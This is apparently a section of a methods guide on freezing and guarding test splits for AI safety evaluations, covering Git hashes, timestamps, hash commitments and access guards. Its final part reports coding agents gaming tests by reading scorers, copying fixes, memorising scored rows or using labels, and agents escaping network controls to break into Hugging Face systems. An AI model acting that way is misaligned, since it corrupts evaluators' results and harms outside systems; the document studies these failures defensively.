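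The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and three families are too few to check it. In the example where the group hid its bad results, the three published families scored 92%, 85% and 78%, which implies a correlation of about 0.03. Adding the three hidden families, which scored 55%, 40% and 30%, raises the estimate to about 0.26. 300 attacks in three families give about as much information as 80 independent attacks if the lower estimate is right, or 11 if the higher one is.

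There is even less evidence for a claim about new families in general, because the group has only three observations of how its detector performs on a new family. A standard 95% interval for the average of those scores (92%, 85% and 78%) runs from about 68% to the 100% maximum. The interval also assumes that the three families are a random sample of those that attackers might use, and nobody has a list of such families to sample from.

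Published intervals usually leave this uncertainty out. Khan and P resample the 566 items but keep the attack texts fixed, so their intervals don't cover new wordings or families. Their five newly worded commands had success rates from 27% to 45% against the same model. Dingeto and Leeney give an interval of 81.4% to 89.6% for attacks by GPT-5.4-mini. This interval treats 269 service responses as independent, although they come from at most 96 scenarios.

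In an extreme case, one Bayizere evaluation set had 17,942 rows made from nine sentences. The project's acceptance check counts distinct sentences, so it returned no verdict on that set, and the preprint gives the number of distinct sentences beside every result. A safety paper could likewise give the number of attack families and the result for each, as in "85% of 300 attacks from three families (92%, 85% and 78%)".

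## What does a tagged commit prove, and what does it not?

After a group draws its test split, it needs to freeze the split before anyone starts on the defence. The usual tool is Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files. Git computes a hash for everything it stores, so one published hash can identify the exact version of every attack in a corpus. The hash is strong evidence of what the files contained, but by itself it doesn't show when they were written.

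### From one attack to one hash

Git stores a project as a set of objects and names each one by its hash. Git's manual builds a small project out of three kinds of object:

- A *blob* holds the contents of one file, without the file's name. Git puts a short header in front of the contents, giving the object's type and its size in bytes, and hashes the two together.
- A *tree* represents a directory. It lists the names of the files and subdirectories, each with its hash.
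- A *commit* holds the hash of the top-level tree, the hashes of any commits directly before it (its parents), a message, and two names with a date beside each. One name is for whoever wrote the change and the other for whoever committed it.

Suppose the invented group commits its 800 attacks, one per file, and later goes back and softens a test attack in `corpus/test/authority/017.txt`. The blob for that file gets a new hash. The tree for `authority` lists that hash, so the tree's hash changes too, as do those of the trees for `test` and `corpus`, the top-level tree and the commit. Every later commit contains its parent's hash, so the later commits' hashes also change. The other 799 files keep their old hashes, and a reader with both versions can find the altered file by comparing the trees.

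This chain of changes happens only if the group alters the old commit. If it instead adds a new commit, as is normal, to soften the attack, the old commit keeps its hash and both versions remain in the history.

### Tags and ancestry

A 40-character hash is awkward to cite, so authors can cite a tag such as `corpus-v1` instead. A *lightweight* tag is only a name and the commit's hash. An *annotated* tag is an object with its own hash, and records who made the tag, a date and a message. A *signed* tag adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The signature shows that the key's holder vouched for that commit, but not when, because the signer's own computer supplies the date.

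The order of commits comes from their parent links, so it holds even if the group set its clock to the wrong year. A commit's hash covers its parents' hashes, so nobody can compute it until the parents are final. If the tagged corpus commit is an ancestor of the first defence commit (its parent, its parent's parent, or further back), the recorded history puts the corpus first, or C before D in the earlier notation.

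Readers should check that the corpus tag is an ancestor of the first defence commit, not just of the released version. Developers can build a detector on a branch that split off before the corpus existed, then merge it with the branch that contains the corpus. The merge descends from both branches, so the corpus tag is an ancestor of the release even though the developers finished the detector first. The tagged commit should also contain no defence code.

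### How the record can mislead

The author's computer supplies both dates in a commit, and the author can set them to anything. According to Git's manual, anyone with the same author data and creation time can in principle reproduce a commit exactly, so a commit made today and dated May 2009 can be identical to one actually made in May 2009. An external timestamp addresses this by providing evidence from another party that the commit's hash existed by a certain time.

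Whoever controls the repository can delete the tag `corpus-v1` and put the same name on a different commit. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the same person can sign the new tag. A paper should therefore print the commit's full hash alongside the tag's name.

Authors can also rewrite history before anyone else sees it, often for good reasons. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026) says that polishing the commit history for reviewers is common in many projects. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), a single command, `git history drop`, now removes a commit and rebuilds the later ones without it. The invented group that hid three bad families could use it to remove the commit that recorded those families' scores, and the published history would show no gap.

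Publishing the corpus commit's hash at the time of the freeze protects only the history up to that point. The group could still delete a later commit that records opening the test split early. It can reduce this risk by pushing every commit to a public server immediately. Even then, Git only records files, so a test run that nobody writes down won't appear in the history.

Large files often sit outside Git. The Git LFS extension replaces each one with a small text file containing its SHA-256 hash (a newer and stronger kind than Git's default). The commit still fixes the file's bytes, although the file could vanish from the server that holds it. If a script downloads the corpus from a web address instead, the commit fixes only the address. The remedy is to commit a list of all outside files with their SHA-256 hashes and to deposit copies in an archive.

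Git also can't rule out that the defence code existed in another repository, or on someone's laptop, long before its first commit here. A first defence commit with thousands of finished lines is a warning sign, but a weak one now that coding agents can write that much in an afternoon. Authors can publish the earlier repositories and describe any previous work on the defence. If readers need more than the authors' word, it is better to have outsiders write the test attacks after the defence is final.

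### SHA-1 and its replacement

Git uses the SHA-1 hash function by default. In 2017, the SHAttered attack produced a SHA-1 collision, two different files with the same hash. In theory, an author could prepare two corpora with the same hash, publish the hash and decide later which corpus to reveal. Forging a match for a file that someone else has already fixed is much harder, and nobody has publicly done it with SHA-1.

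Git's *hash function transition* lists resistance to both kinds of forgery among Git's needs, and records that in late 2018 the project chose SHA-256 to replace SHA-1. Git has meanwhile moved to a hardened SHA-1, as DevClass reports, but its developers still think it prudent to stop using every variant of SHA-1.

Git's move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 has been slow. According to Git's list of breaking changes, SHA-256 will become the default for new repositories in version 3.0. GitLab says the developers now plan to release that version in spring 2027. GitLab's hosting service already supports SHA-256 repositories, and GitHub has announced a private beta. Existing repositories won't switch automatically, and a developer on the Git mailing list explains that a clone always uses the original's algorithm. If a group tags a corpus in a public GitHub repository this autumn, the tag will therefore almost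 certainly depend on SHA-1.

The group can close this gap by also publishing a SHA-256 hash computed directly from the corpus files. Signing the tag or timestamping the commit isn't enough, because both identify the files only through their SHA-1 hashes.

SHA-1 collisions are probably the least of the problems with a Git record. Anyone can backdate a commit in seconds, whereas producing a collision takes heavy computation and leaves strange blocks of bytes in the files. Readers would probably notice those blocks in a plain-text corpus, but perhaps not in an image corpus.

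### Fixing a test split without showing it

A group may want to keep its test attacks secret from its own developers, and from companies that train models on public data. It can still freeze them by publishing a hash commitment, which is different from a Git commit:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ data)

The salt is a long random string, and ‖ means joining the salt and the data end to end. The group publishes the commitment before defence work starts and keeps the salt and data secret. After the test, it releases both so that anyone can recompute the hash.

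The commitment has to be *binding*, meaning the group can't find different data that give the same hash, whatever salt it chooses. SHA-256's collision resistance ensures this. The commitment also has to be *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the data from the hash. If the data are guessable, hiding them requires the salt. Suppose the group published a plain hash of an alphabetical list of its three test families. There are only 56 ways to choose three families from eight, so a developer could hash all 56 lists and see which one matched. A random 256-bit salt makes that search infeasible.

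The salt also needs a fixed length. Otherwise the group could later claim that the first attack in the file was part of the salt, and drop that attack from the test without changing the hash.

Even a perfect commitment does not stop the group from choosing which results to report. The group could publish commitments to ten test splits and open only the one on which its defence looks best, so its frozen plan should name a single commitment. Nobody can force the group to open that commitment after a bad result, but readers can treat an unopened commitment as a missing result.

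If the group wants to reveal some attacks and keep the rest secret, it can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each attack with its own salt, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. The group publishes this last hash, the root, along with the number of attacks. To reveal the third of four attacks, the group releases that attack, its salt, the hash of the fourth, and the joint hash of the first two. A reader can then recompute the root from these and check that it matches the published one.

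With 300 attacks, revealing one requires at most nine extra hashes. A reviewer could pick 20 attacks at random to inspect, and the other 280 would remain secret. Each attack needs a separate salt because a shared one, once revealed, would let a reader test guesses about the attacks still hidden.

Git stores data in a hash tree without salts. Its hashes fix the contents of a secret corpus but don't reliably hide them, especially if the attacks come from public collections.

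### Two freezes enforced in software

Two preprints from 2026 use programs to enforce a freeze, though neither is about a safety defence. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can work out the laws of three imaginary or outdated versions of physics. For each version, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts under one preregistration file before generating any results. The file's header contains its SHA-256 hash, and a Git tag marks the commit. A pre-commit hook (a script that Git runs before it accepts a commit) recomputes the hash and rejects the commit if it doesn't match. A second check repeats this on every commit and pull request. If Zhang finds a flaw in a plan, the old file stays and a new version gets its own tag and hash.

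This record does preserve some wrong predictions. For example, the file still contains Zhang's prediction that in the third world, models would most often go wrong by assuming a hidden quantity such as energy. That assumption caused only one of the eight failures at the first stage.

The freeze also didn't stop Zhang from revising the test. In two of the worlds, Zhang ran an initial version and later locked a second one that added a paragraph asking models for the smallest possible set of rules. Pass rates rose in both worlds, and the headline results come from the second version. Readers can see the revisions because the preprint lists all five locked versions.

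The list gives only the first 12 characters of each commit's hash, which would be too few to guard against a dishonest author. Someone could prepare two versions in advance whose hashes share those 12 characters after a few tens of millions of tries, which would take a laptop less than a minute. Zhang avoids this problem for the preregistration files by also printing their full SHA-256 hashes. But a file can't practically contain a hash of all its own bytes, because writing the hash into the file changes the file. The check must leave some bytes out, and Zhang's verification instructions don't specify which.

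*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) studies whether a second language model can improve the software tests that a first one has written, scoring the tests by how many planted bugs they catch. Otterson's experiment command runs only if the protocol file is byte-identical to the version in the latest commit. This catches uncommitted edits, but an amendment should pass once it is committed. The protocol went through ten numbered amendments and one change to the prompt template, and Otterson logged the reasons for each.

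The frozen protocol didn't prevent a false result. In the first experiment, a second model from a different company seemed to do far better than one from the same company, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The main cause was a length limit that had cut off the wordier model's replies. A review of the finished analysis found the fault, and after the repair the p-value was 0.0625, above the preregistered threshold of 0.05.

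The two designs have different gaps because Zhang's checks run when someone commits a file, while Otterson's check runs when someone starts the experiment. Neither design can stop a determined author who controls the repository from bypassing the checks.

| What the author does | Zhang's checks | Otterson's check | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the plan, runs the experiment and restores the plan without committing | Don't run | Stops the experiment | Prompts saved with the results |
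| Commits an edited plan, with a new header hash if it has one | Accept it | Accepts it | The commit history or an earlier published hash |
| Switches off the check | No protection | No protection | The history of the check's own files, if it is complete |
| Gets the results first, then builds a history in the right order | No protection | No protection | Evidence from outside the repository |

These checks are still useful because they can catch honest mistakes, such as changing a prompt and forgetting to record it. A stricter check would compare the plan with a hash published in advance instead of the latest commit, and would run on a machine the researcher doesn't control.

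For the second experiment, Otterson pushed the protocol to a public repository before writing the program that would run it. Otterson also committed the first model's tests to Git before the second model could add to them, and had pushed 20 of the 21 frozen sets publicly by then. The last set was a replacement. Rerunning one of the frozen sets had caught a bug that the same tests had missed before, so the protocol required Otterson to discard that set and draw another. Otterson committed the replacement locally and published it only with the final results, so readers have only the local record as evidence that it was frozen before the second model could add to it.

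## How can an outsider be sure when something was frozen?

An external timestamp is evidence from someone other than the author that specific data existed by a certain time. If the invented group gets a timestamp at noon on 3 March for the hash of its 800-attack corpus, a reader knows that the group had the whole corpus by then. The group may have finished the corpus months earlier, but it can't have added an attack on 4 March without changing the hash.

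A timestamp on the corpus doesn't show when the detector was written. If the group also timestamps its first defence code on 10 March, that shows the code existed by then, but it may have existed since January. So even if the corpus has a solid date, readers still have to take the group's word that it had not yet written any defence code when the corpus was frozen.

To show that A came before B, a reader needs a latest possible date for A and an earliest possible date for B. Most timestamping methods supply only latest possible dates, which cannot prove the order by themselves. Authors who use these methods usually rely on their own logs for the earliest possible date.

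### Push logs

The simplest method is to push the commit to a public server straight away. The hosting company's computer records when the push arrived, whereas the dates inside the commit come from the author's computer. On GitHub, a reader can look up the push time in the repository's activity log and check that the push contained the commit whose hash appears in the paper.

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026), a preprint that replicates an earlier study of language models, lists GitHub's time for each step. Rocchia tagged the protocol on a local machine on 13 October 2026, before generating the test cases, but did not push it to the public repository until 14 October at 12:25:43 UTC. The same push included the finished list of 100 cases, so GitHub's log shows that both existed by then, but not that the protocol came first.

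The model's answers reached GitHub 88 minutes later, at 13:53:34. That timestamp also shows only the latest time the answers could have been produced, so Rocchia could in principle have had them before the first push. The claim that no answers existed at 12:25 depends on Rocchia's own run records.

How often an author pushes also matters. In the first phase of the study, Rocchia's hand-made labels and the results arrived in one push. In the second, the labels arrived almost nine minutes before the results, so a reader at least knows that Rocchia didn't revise the labels after publishing the results.

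A reader who relies on a push log has to trust the host and hope the repository survives. Dasgupta and Nuyujukian (2025) point out in *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science* that the owner of a GitHub repository can delete it or edit its history. They add that, for this reason, *Nature* and *Science* no longer accept GitHub as the place to deposit code. Rocchia likewise concedes that the checks can't rule out a parallel branch or a rewritten history on the server.

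### Registries and archives

OSF, the Open Science Framework, is a free service run by a nonprofit, the Center for Open Science. An author uploads a plan, or just the hashes of some files, and submits it as a registration. OSF keeps a dated copy that the author can't quietly replace. The author can embargo the registration to keep it private for a time. Once the files are released, a reader can compare them with the registered hashes. The reader has to trust the Center for Open Science to record dates honestly, but not the author's computer.

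Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, a preprint on software that spots unusual graphs, such as odd molecules, registered hashes with OSF at four milestones:

- **13 October, 18:54 UTC:** the plan and its first amendments, before the authors looked at the combined results for the main detectors.
- **14 October, 00:11 UTC:** before they ran their final analysis code on the pooled results.
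- **14 October, 04:14 UTC:** before they ran the neural detectors on graphs with planted structural changes.
- **16 October, 01:48 UTC:** the final results of the paper's first version.

An outsider can rely on OSF for the times and the hashes. The "before" in the first three entries rests on the authors' own account, because OSF doesn't record when anyone ran a detector or looked at a score. Lu and Yan had written the plan about 18 hours before the first registration, and some of the runs it governed had already started by then. They disclose that the plan's header and its file date disagree by 29 minutes, which shows that private dates can be unreliable.

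The paper's second version added eight follow-up studies that have no external timestamp from before their results. The evidence for their timing is run logs and a private repository, to which Lu and Yan committed each amendment within five minutes of writing it. In one case, they recorded some analysis choices after seeing the result, and the evidence that they had made those choices beforehand is code saved at 10:18 for a run at 10:21. They describe the follow-ups as "specified in advance, not as pre-registered", which seems right.

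Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, preserves the files as well as a date. Anyone can submit the address of a public repository. The archive copies the files and history and records a snapshot, which is the state of every branch and tag at that time. A reader can then check whether the snapshot contains the corpus commit. The archived copy stays the same even if the authors later delete the repository or move the tag.

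Software Heritage records the date it visited a repository, which may be some time after the push. The reader has to trust the archive's clock and records. The archive identifies files and commits by the same SHA-1 hashes as Git, so the corpus still needs its own SHA-256 hash. The archive is public, so a secret test split should go in only as a salted hash.

### Signed timestamps

A group that doesn't want to publish anything yet can use a timestamping authority. The protocol for this is RFC 3161, an Internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. It works as follows:

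1. The author computes the hash of a file and sends it to the authority, usually with a large random number called a nonce.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It never sees the file.
3. It returns a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the author's nonce, all under its digital signature.
4. The author checks the signature, the hash and the nonce. A matching nonce shows that the reply is not an old one that someone has sent again.
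5. A reader later recomputes the file's hash, compares it with the one in the token, and checks the signature against the authority's certificate.

The last step needs no contact with the authority or the author. A research centre can also run its own service. *Open Science and Artificial Intelligence for supporting the sustainability of the SRC* (Garrido, Sánchez-Expósito and colleagues, 2025) describes one for radio astronomy data, with a clock that follows Spain's naval observatory. For a safety paper, the authority should be independent of the authors, because whoever holds the signing key can sign any date.

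Each token gives the time to the second or better and can include its accuracy. Unless both tokens come from one authority that guarantees their order, a reader can tell which of the two came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. If each is accurate to one second, for example, the times must be more than two seconds apart.

The token doesn't record who requested it, so a group could timestamp several plans and later show only one, as it could with hash commitments.

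Dasgupta and Nuyujukian recommend a script that requests a timestamp after every Git commit and adds the timestamp to a public record. This makes a rewritten history easier to notice, because a deleted commit leaves its timestamp behind. But the script runs on the author's machine, and the author can switch it off.

### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps removes the need to trust a single authority by using Bitcoin, whose public ledger grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old block would mean redoing an enormous amount of computation. Todd, in *opentimestamps announcement*, explains the steps:

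1. The author's program hashes the file and sends the hash to public "calendar" servers.
2. Each server joins all the hashes it receives within a second into a hash tree.
3. The author gets an incomplete proof, which relies on the calendar to supply the rest later.
4. The calendar combines many such trees and puts the final hash into one Bitcoin transaction. This usually takes a few hours.
5. The author "upgrades" the proof by downloading the missing hashes, which lead from the file to the header of a Bitcoin block.
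6. A reader repeats the hashing and checks that the result matches the block header.

One transaction can cover any number of files, so authors pay nothing. The calendars can't forge a date, because the reader checks the proof against Bitcoin. But a calendar can go offline, and an author who hasn't upgraded the proof by then may lose it. For this reason, the program in Todd's announcement sends the hash to two calendars by default.

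Bitcoin timestamps are imprecise because the computer that creates a block also sets its time. Todd estimates that this time is very likely right to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) proposes using the certificate system behind secure websites to make these dates more precise, a method that could work alongside OpenTimestamps.

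That imprecision matters in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026), a preprint that examines whether corrections to EU laws, Internet standards and scientific papers reach the datasets developers use to train language models. Before each step of the study, Gracia wrote down the question, the measures and the pass marks, hashed them together with the scripts, and sent the hash to OpenTimestamps. The Bitcoin block came before the first results for four steps, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for the other three.

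Gracia may still have written those three plans on time. A hash can wait hours for its block, so an author who submits a plan and starts work at once can easily get results before the block appears. Block times are also too imprecise to settle a difference of 22 minutes either way. Gracia accepts that the order in those three steps rests only on the study's own logs. The other four steps also depend partly on the logs, which supply the time of the first results. Waiting for the block, plus a margin of a few hours, before starting each run would have made the dates much more useful.

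A timestamp covers only the stamped version. Gracia reports that 95.5% of the EU corrections the study could test are missing from a legal dataset. This headline figure depends on a search rule that Gracia lengthened after the original rule failed an accuracy check. The longer rule passed a check on fresh examples but has no timestamp. The preprint discloses the change.

### Comparing the methods

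| Method | Precision | Cost | Whom or what the reader must trust | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push log | Seconds | Free on public hosts | The hosting company | Weak, since the owner can delete the repository |
| OSF registration | About a minute | Free | The Center for Open Science | Good while OSF lasts |
| Software Heritage snapshot | Time of the archive's visit, which may come after the push | Free | The archive | Good, and it keeps the files too |
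| RFC 3161 token | Seconds | Free or paid, depending on the authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Good if the author keeps the token and certificates, and renews the stamp as cryptography ages |
| OpenTimestamps | Two or three hours, after a wait of a few hours | Free | Bitcoin's ledger, with no single organisation in charge | Good once the author has upgraded and saved the proof |

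No method is best on every count. A signed token gives a precise time, but a dishonest authority could fake it, so a group can also get a Bitcoin proof for the same hash. That proof gives only a rough time but is very hard to fake. Getting both takes a few minutes.

The group still needs to deposit a copy of the corpus in an archive, because neither a token nor a Bitcoin proof preserves it. Dasgupta and Nuyujukian compare nine places to store research files and prefer Zenodo, a nonprofit archive that doesn't let authors alter a deposit after publication.

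### Proving that something did not exist earlier

To show the earliest date a file could have been finished, an author can include a value in it that nobody could have known beforehand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a Randomness Beacon that publishes a signed random value, called a pulse, every minute. *OConsent* (2022), a proposal for recording people's consent to the use of their data, reproduces the record of the pulse from 15:25:00 UTC on 28 September 2020. Any file that contains that pulse's value must have been finished after NIST published it. If the author also gets a timestamp for the file at 16:00 UTC that day, a reader knows that the file was finished in the 35 minutes between.

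This works for the file as a whole but not for everything in it. A developer can paste today's value into a detector that has been ready for a year. An earliest date is useful only when nobody could have done the work without the random value. A new model's release date can also set an earliest date, as in the protocol by Thomas and colleagues.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, a preprint, let a pulse shape the work. The study asked whether two language models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when they receive it as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. It had 16 blocks, each with two slots, and a coin toss in each block decided which slot got the instructions. Panossian took the tosses from a NIST pulse that didn't exist yet:

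assignment = SHA-256(label ‖ hash of the sealed plan ‖ value of the pulse)

The label is a fixed piece of text, and the first 16 bits of the result are the 16 coin tosses. Panossian sealed the plan, the code and the pass criteria, which together specified one future pulse, and got an RFC 3161 timestamp at 17:33:22 UTC on 7 August 2026. NIST published the pulse at 19:28:00. The plan was therefore fixed at least 1 hour 54 minutes before the assignment could be known. Anyone can check this from the timestamp and NIST's public record, without using Panossian's logs.

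Panossian also sent the hash to three OpenTimestamps calendars. When she or he checked the study's 76 OpenTimestamps proofs, 71 led to Bitcoin blocks, and the other five were still pending because they dated from that same day. Until its author upgrades a pending proof, a reader can't verify it without the calendar. Even a complete Bitcoin proof couldn't have shown by itself whether the plan came before the pulse, because the gap between them was shorter than the likely error in Bitcoin's timestamps.

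The dates show that Panossian didn't fit the plan to the assignment, but someone could still have tried both formats on the same models beforehand. Panossian admits that the records can't rule out undisclosed requests, because the company that runs the models doesn't publicly sign its responses.

Panossian also needed four seals to complete the study. Technical faults ended the first two attempts before Panossian had drawn an assignment. In the third, Panossian drew one and collected all 320 model responses before discovering that the next command couldn't run. According to the study's archive, nobody had computed any result by then. An author who can discard a seal after seeing the draw could keep drawing until a good one came up, so it matters that Panossian published a timestamped account of each abandoned attempt. The study's hypothesis also failed, which makes selective redrawing less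 likely.

The hypothetical group could finish its detector and then generate test attacks, using a pulse from a public randomness beacon as the seed. It would first get a signed timestamp for one hash covering the detector, thresholds, scoring rules, attack generator and a plan that names a pulse due several hours later. The group could still have practised on attacks from the same generator with other seeds.

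A pulse can also determine which families are held out. The group would first get a timestamp for the corpus of eight families, then use a later pulse to select three for the test, which shows that the group didn't pick the easy ones itself. But the dates wouldn't show whether the group had already built its detector on all eight families before the draw.

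## How does a test-split access guard work, and who should hold the key?

Timestamps can show that a group froze its detector on 10 April and published its test score on 12 April, but not whether somebody read the test attacks in March. An access guard is meant to prevent or record such early access. The simplest guard is to keep the test data in a separate folder, and the most demanding is to have an outside organisation run the test without ever handing over the data.

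How much a guard proves depends mostly on who can remove it. If the builders control both the guard and the data, the guard can prevent mistakes, but readers still have to trust the builders.

| Guard | Accident | Temptation | Deliberate cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate folder | Stops some | Barely helps | No protection |
| Loader with a final-evaluation flag | Stops most | Adds one deliberate step | No protection |
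| Loader that checks the freeze and records openings | Stops most and records others | Makes an ordinary peek leave a trace | The author can bypass the loader or edit the record |
| Encrypted labels or data | Stops nearly all | Works well if the key is out of reach | Works only if someone else holds the key and no other copy exists |
| Outside custodian | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all | Requires a leak or the custodian's help |

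### A folder and a flag

The invented group could start by moving its 300 test attacks into their own folder, so a training script that loads the whole development folder can't pick them up. But anyone can still open the new folder, and a text search of the project will print any matching lines from the test attacks.

A flag makes loading the test split a deliberate step. The group writes one loading function that stops with an error unless the caller sets `final_evaluation=True`. This catches a developer who runs the wrong script, but not one who opens the file in a text editor, and it leaves no record of who set the flag or when.

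Access to test scores also needs a guard, because a builder can tune a defence to its test score without reading any of the attacks. The early preview in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* came from a separate check on a workstation that used a stand-in for the registered threshold, so a flag in the registered evaluation script would not have stopped it.

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), a preprint on an AI system that learns to write injections, limits the feedback instead. On training rows, the system can learn from the target model's reasoning and a full record of its actions. Test rows have no success label and allow only one query to the target, so the system gets almost no feedback to tune on.

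### A loader that checks the freeze

A stronger loader also checks that the defence and the plan are final, records the opening, and won't run twice:

```
function run_final_test(flag, defence, plan, test_file):
    stop unless flag is "FINAL"
    stop unless defence and plan are committed and unmodified
    stop unless defence, plan and test_file match their published hashes
    stop if a record of an earlier opening exists
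    write a record: time, person or program, commit, hashes
    copy the record to a server the builders cannot edit
    scores = evaluate(defence, test_file)
    save scores without overwriting anything
    return scores
```

The function writes its record before it runs the defence on the test attacks, so a run that crashes halfway still leaves a trace. It returns scores instead of attacks, so the developers don't see which attacks the defence missed. The comparison with published hashes catches edits that somebody has already committed. If the test split is secret, its published hash needs a salt.

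*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), a preprint on how neural networks represent fluid flow, used a test-split access guard in two of its three studies. The loader opened a test set only if the frozen evaluation script had set a flag and the named preregistration was committed and unmodified. Modgil also committed the SHA-256 hash of every trained model before opening the test sets. The first study relied instead on a written rule that the test sets be used only once.

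Both guarded studies reported partial failures. In one, the plan required a training technique to lower a certain score by at least 0.20 in two types of model, but in one type it lowered the score by only 0.149. Models from Modgil's exploratory phase would have passed on the same data, with a reduction of 0.262, but the plan required freshly trained models. In the other study, three of five models met the criteria, but the plan required four. Modgil later checked one of the passing models without a particular processing step, and used exploratory data rather than reopen the used test set.

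In the preprint, the loader added a line to a log inside the repository when it opened a test set, which made Git report the repository as modified. It is better to keep the log outside the files that the loader checks. The loader also accepted the preregistrations while their status lines still contained the word "DRAFT", because it checked only whether the files had changed.

Rehearsing the run on development data is worth the time, because if the only permitted test run crashes, the researcher must either accept an incomplete result or open the test split a second time. Modgil's validation run for the first study crashed at the last line it printed, and Modgil fixed the fault before running the test.

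None of this would have stopped deliberate cheating. Modgil's data come from a simulator, and the repository contains the code and settings to regenerate them, so the author could have recreated a sealed set without calling the loader.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) uses a similar guard, a runner that won't start unless the sealed files match. Its authors pushed the commit with those files to a server before collecting the main data. The pushed copy can't show whether anyone read the data through another program.

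### What goes into the access record

An access record should list failed runs and copies as well as successful tests. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), a preprint on predicting what happens when researchers switch genes off, reports exactly one scientific evaluation of its frozen test split. Its access ledger lists two other contacts, an unfinished run before the freeze and a diagnostic check afterwards. The authors decline to give a single total because the surviving records don't support one. For a second group of datasets, they can date the first documented access but can't rule out an earlier, unrecorded one.

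*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a preprint on a language model tuned for longevity, includes a numbered log of the study's contacts with the text of held-out items. The log lists a copy of the draft plan that went to a reviewer and a copy of the item file on the machine that ran the study. A guard on the original file does not protect such copies. Before uploading the plan and its supporting files to OSF, the authors also searched them for the text of every item, and included a known match to check that the search worked.

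The record should name programs as well as people. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) discloses three early readings of one experiment's results while a related experiment was still running. The author's coding assistant made the first, at the author's request, when the related experiment had completed one of its 20 pairs of runs. A reviewer made the second at five pairs, and the third came at ten, during drafting. With those details, a reader can work out which later decisions the results might have influenced.

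### Encrypting the test

Encryption makes peeking harder because the file is unreadable without a key. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, used it in a preprint on whether language models improve their answers by revising them. They wanted a rule that would accept a revision only when the model's confidence in its first answer fell below some threshold. Their procedure had three steps:

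1. Encrypt the labels of the held-out half of the examples when generating the data.
2. Choose the threshold using the other half, and freeze it.
3. Decrypt the held-out labels and score the rule once.

The most promising case was a mid-sized model answering trivia questions. An exploratory analysis had picked the best of five confidence measures and the best threshold in hindsight, and found a possible gain of 0.020 on the held-out half. In the sealed test, which fixed the measure and threshold beforehand, the gain was only 0.005. The two analyses also used different baselines and scoring, so hindsight doesn't explain the whole difference.

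Chen and colleagues describe the encryption as a safeguard against the analyst's own temptation to peek. That is a fair description, because the tasks came from public benchmarks and a determined analyst could have looked up the answers. The authors applied four of the seals retrospectively and leave those four out of their main summaries. The Git tags on their plans were internal, so outsiders have to trust the authors about when they fixed the plans.

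Encrypting only the labels would do little to protect a jailbreak detector's test set. A developer who reads a test prompt asking for a convincing phishing email knows its label and can write a rule for its wording. A safety group should therefore encrypt the texts too. It also has to keep the key away from the developers, because a key in the same project folder protects the test set only slightly better than the flag does. The group could split the key between a member and an outsider, so that neither can open the file alone.

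Encryption protects the test split only until the final run. The program has to decrypt the attacks to run the detector on them, and whoever controls the machine can copy them then. Anyone who kept an unencrypted copy from when the group wrote the attacks doesn't need the key.

### Can a coding agent read the test files?

A coding agent that runs commands under a developer's account can usually read every file the developer can. If the test split is on that machine, the agent can open it directly or change the loader. It may also read the attacks by accident, for instance when searching the project for a phrase.

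Agents have sought test answers in other settings. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) lists documented cases from tests of coding agents. One model inspected the running scoring program to retrieve an answer the program had already computed, and another copied the official fixes from a repository's commit history. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for material related to their tasks. An agent that builds a defence is preparing for a test rather than taking one, but it too may gain from seeing the answers.

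When a group tags its corpus in Git, deleting the test folder from the current version leaves the attacks in earlier commits, where an agent can find them. The group should therefore keep the test data out of the agent's repository from the start and commit only a salted hash of it.

Telling an agent about the test helps, but it doesn't prove that the agent didn't game its score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had unsupervised agents write programs to analyse Quran recitation data. One agent memorised the rows that determined its score, while another kept to general methods even when this lowered its score. Literal memorising stopped once the instructions disclosed that there was a held-out split. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an earlier study that found 403 runs, across 34 tasks and 13 agents, in which an agent raised its public score through shortcuts, mostly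 by using the public labels. Stronger models did so more often. An explicit instruction not to use the labels mostly ended the practice, but a reader can't rule it out on the basis of the instruction alone.

Forbidding the use of test scores is also a weaker safeguard than withholding them. *ASIA* (2026), a preprint on an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems, barred its agent from choosing models by their test results. The system still logged those results to monitor progress, and the authors concede that the logged results may have influenced the agent's reasoning.

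Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what two technical guards achieve. One denied and logged any attempt to read test files during training. The other computed the score with a clean outside copy of the scoring code, so that changes to the agent's copy had no effect. They tried scripted attacks on both weaknesses in 120 runs per set-up for each of two language models:

- With no guard, both attacks succeeded every time.
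- With only the file guard, the agent could still alter the scoring code.
- With only the protected scorer, it could still read the test data.
- With both guards, neither attack ever succeeded.

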